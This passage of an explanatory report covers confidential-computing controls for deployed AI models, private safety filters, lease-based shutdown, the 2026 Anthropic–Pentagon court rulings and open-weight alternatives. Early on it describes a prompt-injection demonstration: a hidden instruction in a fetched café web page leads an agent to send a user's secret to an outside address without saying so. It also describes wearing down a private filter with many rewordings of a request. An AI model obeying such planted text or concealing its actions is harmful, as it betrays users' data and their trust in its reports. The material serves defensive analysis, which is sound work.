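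The company running the service could try to keep two logs and show the user only the one with nothing suspicious in it. To prevent this, the log's TEE creates its own signing key, and each copy of the model's program commits to one such key when it starts. The user checks which key that is before sending any data, and later accepts only records signed with it.

In a demonstration, a user told an AI agent a secret and asked the agent not to share it. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The web page the agent fetched contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address, and the agent obeyed without mentioning this in its answer. CORDE is not designed to stop such a leak, but the log showed the user exactly what had gone out. A second agent inside the TEE then read the conversation and reported the cause to the company, leaving out the secret.

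Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on protected servers with an NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud, using tasks in which an agent often calls outside services. The logging made each task take 0.44% longer. They assume that the TEE hardware is secure, which is a less safe assumption when the server is in a customer's own building.

CORDE is designed to protect users from the company that runs the service, but a developer could adapt it for a bank. A filter inside the TEE would send the developer a short safety report, and the bank could verify from the log that the report contained nothing else. The bank could block a report that incriminated it, so the developer would have to make the reports a condition of renewing the model's lease.

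A filter at a customer's site is also easier to defeat by trial and error. Someone who tries a thousand wordings of a forbidden request on the developer's servers leaves a thousand entries in the developer's logs. In a private TEE, nobody else can see the attempts by default, so the program itself must count refusals and either report them or lock itself. The count, like the record of a lease, must survive a restart. When the developer improves the filter, every site has to install the new version. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads the team building private safety checks at OpenAI, lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the challenges with such systems.

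*HE-Guardrail* (2026) adapts existing checks to homomorphic encryption, so that they can run on prompts that stay encrypted throughout. One of these checks, JBShield, compares the model's internal values with two patterns, one derived from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and the other from the difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. It flags a prompt as a jailbreak if it matches both closely enough. Homomorphic encryption is still too slow for this to replace a filter in a TEE.

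*FuseFSS* (2026), which speeds up another method of running models on hidden prompts, acknowledges that such progress may make abuse harder to monitor. It suggests verifying users, limiting their requests and auditing the answers where the system reveals them. At a bank, the answers are normally revealed on the bank's side, so the bank would be auditing itself. At an isolated ministry, even a report from inside the TEE has to wait for the courier who brings the next lease. The developer might learn weeks later that the filter had refused 40 requests in one category, and would learn nothing about the requests it had allowed.

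## Who can switch a model off, and the site operator's objection

A developer that can stop a thief from running its model can stop a paying customer in the same way. The key broker withholds the key or the next renewal, and the model shuts down whether the site stole it, missed a payment or did nothing wrong. Many site operators who have no wish to steal weights object to this power. In 2026 a related objection, about a developer's influence over a model it had already delivered, reached two American courts.

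### What a refusal does to the people who depend on a model

The biggest risk for a hospital is an ordinary outage of the key service. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes and renews its permission halfway through each lease. A key service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If all nine hours fall in one night, a hospital with one-hour leases loses the model within an hour. With one-day leases, it has at least 12 hours left when the outage starts, so it may not notice unless a server restarts during the outage.

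For a bank, a commercial dispute is more likely. The developer might double its price when the contract comes up for renewal. A bank that has rebuilt its customer support around the model can't hold out for long, so the developer may get the higher price without withholding a key.

An ally's ministry also depends on a foreign government, because the developer has to obey the law of its own country. The ministry could lose its model even if it has no dispute with the company. The US government already has a say in who gets the strongest models, as it did with Mythos 5.

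An army has to consider that an enemy who captured the key service could disable the model without stealing any weights. If the enemy refused every renewal, the model would stop at all of the army's sites as the leases ran out, perhaps on the eve of an attack. American generals had the same fear about locks on nuclear weapons.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. They were looser than the commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could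 not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its policy.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the first, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

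The Pentagon's objection was about who decides. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told Anthropic in February 2026 that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the government, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may turn down the government's business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system leaves commanders unsure whether the system will work, even if the supplier means no harm.

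Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. These threats were contradictory because they treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable, and the California judge later counted this against the government. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The agency that buys technology for much of the government announced the same day that it was suspending all Anthropic models. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two different laws, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude.

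So the customer cut off Anthropic. The court record shows no attempt by Anthropic to stop any military use of Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The influence Anthropic had

In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had it, and the government offered no rebuttal. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn statement, but a week later he filed another statement in which he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

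Anthropic's influence was therefore much weaker than the power a developer gets from leases.

| Power over the customer's copy | Anthropic, over Claude Gov | A developer that renews leases |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a copy that is already running | No | Yes, when the lease ends |
| Alter a copy that is already running | No | No |
| Decide in training which tasks the model refuses | Yes, before delivery | Yes, before delivery |
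| Supply a new version that behaves differently | Yes, if it passes the customer's tests | Yes, and it can end the old version's lease |
| Forbid uses by contract | Yes | Yes |

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. These tests should catch a model that openly refuses common military tasks. They could miss one that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, but that is true of any supplier's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

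### Two rulings on two laws

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, but Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Her evidence included an email Michael sent to Amodei the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

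A month later, on 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Its ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), applied a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense. It said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

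Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court relied on Anthropic's control of training and its theoretical ability to supply updates, and that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a remote switch. The majority did not find that Anthropic had one. In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system built on Claude might fail to engage when needed.

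The court also pointed out that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users before. The case described in the California record only weakly supports this fear. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage listed beside it. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that openly insists on lawful limits must give in or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

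Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the California court made its order against the other measures permanent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government had urged the court to refuse.

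The appeals ruling could matter even more to a developer that does install a lock. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, in National Law Review, warns that the ruling could reach ordinary commercial features. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying can "deny" the government access, which is one of the verbs in the law. A lease that ends unless the developer renews it has the same effect. This is a prediction by lawyers, and an agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was available. But a developer that adds leases to protect its weights from thieves may give the Pentagon a better reason to exclude it than Anthropic did.

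### Open weights as a way out of dependence

A ministry that downloads published weights and runs them on its own machines doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using them. It can keep one version for as long as it likes, and it can retrain the model to remove refusals it doesn't want, which would have resolved much of the Pentagon's complaint.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July, compares open weights to open-source software, which anyone may study and modify and which now runs most of the internet and some US military systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that American rules penalising them would let other countries lead in open models.

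The comparison with software is only partly right. A programmer can read open-source code and repair it, but nobody can read billions of weights and find a hidden behaviour that the maker trained in. Most ministries also could not train the next version themselves, so they would still depend on someone else to publish it.

That supply is uncertain, because many leading open models are Chinese. CNAS (2026) relayed a Reuters report in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. By October Beijing had announced draft export controls, which CNAS discussed in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a possible turn away from China's long-standing support for open models. If China stopped publishing, a ministry's existing copy would keep working and slowly become outdated.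 This would be much less disruptive than an expired lease, which would stop the model at once.

The main reply is that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. The ministry gets a model that no foreign government can switch off, but criminal gangs and hostile armies get it too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers use a risk assessment to decide how openly to release each model, but the assessment has to be right the first time because published weights can't be recalled. Withholding weights has limits too. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army, and a lock on American models would not prevent that.

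A hospital could run a locked model every day and keep a weaker published one on disk as a backup. If the developer or its key service failed, the locked model would shut down and free the processors for the backup, so the hospital's summaries would get worse instead of stopping. The backup creates hardly any new danger, since anyone can already download that model.

### Compromises over the power to refuse

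Developers and customers could also share control of the lock. The table assumes that the hardware works as intended.

| Arrangement | Who can still misuse the model | Who can still cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and customer must both approve | The customer, until the developer refuses | The developer alone |
| Any two of developer, customer and an independent holder | The customer, while the independent holder supports it | The developer and the independent holder together |
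| Escrow, with release after a listed event | The customer, once the agent has released the permission | The developer, for any reason not on the list |
| Revocation only on agreed grounds | The customer, in ways the grounds omit or while an arbiter decides | The developer, on those grounds or by breaking the contract |
| One-year lease | The customer, for up to a year | The developer, when the lease ends |

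**Joint approval** doesn't answer the operator's objection, because the developer can still stop the model by withholding its approval. Letting either party approve would remove that veto, but the customer could then run the model indefinitely. Joint approval is more useful for updates. If the customer must sign a new version before it can replace the old one, the developer can't secretly substitute an altered model, which the Pentagon said it feared. The customer would also need a promise that the old version's lease will continue while it tests the new one.

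An independent key holder can break a deadlock between the developer and the customer. The three should vote only on renewals, through a sealed device at the site that releases the decryption key only to approved programs. If they shared the key itself, the customer and the independent holder could together unlock the weights without the developer.

The harder problem is finding a holder both sides trust. An American company would have to obey the same US order as the developer, so an ally's ministry would want a holder in a third country, and the US government might not allow that for the most capable American models. In the Pentagon's case, the holder would also have needed clearance to examine secret operations.

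Software buyers sometimes use **escrow**, in which a third party keeps a program's source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt. An escrow agent for a model could hold a long-lasting permission and hand it over if the developer closed down or its key service failed for more than, say, 48 hours. This suits the hospital, because an agent can easily verify both events. Escrow works badly for disputes about use, because if "wrongful refusal" were also grounds for handing over the permission, the agent would first have to decide who was right.

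**Agreed grounds** in the contract might limit revocation to theft, a court order or 90 days without payment, but a developer that controls renewals can still refuse one for another reason and leave the customer to sue. Suing is an unpredictable remedy when time is short. Anthropic sued the US government in two courts on 9 March. The California judge suspended the government's measures within three weeks, but the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

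A stronger version would let an arbiter, instead of the developer, decide on revocation. Because a customer can block a shutdown message, the arbiter would have to sign the lease renewals, and could then switch the model off by refusing to sign.

**Long leases** give the customer time to find a replacement. The Pentagon was still removing Claude after more than six months, so a large organisation might reasonably ask for at least six months' notice. A one-year lease that the developer renews every six months would provide this, because it would always have six to twelve months left to run. However, a site that misused the model could also keep using it for that long after the developer decided to stop renewing. That may be tolerable for a model that drafts letters, but much less so for one that can break into computer networks.

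None of these arrangements would satisfy an army that accepts no outside veto. The Pentagon already had a copy of Claude Gov that no outsider could stop or monitor, and it still rejected two written limits on how it could use the model. A developer with such a customer has to decide before delivery which uses it can accept, because afterwards it can only complain or sue.
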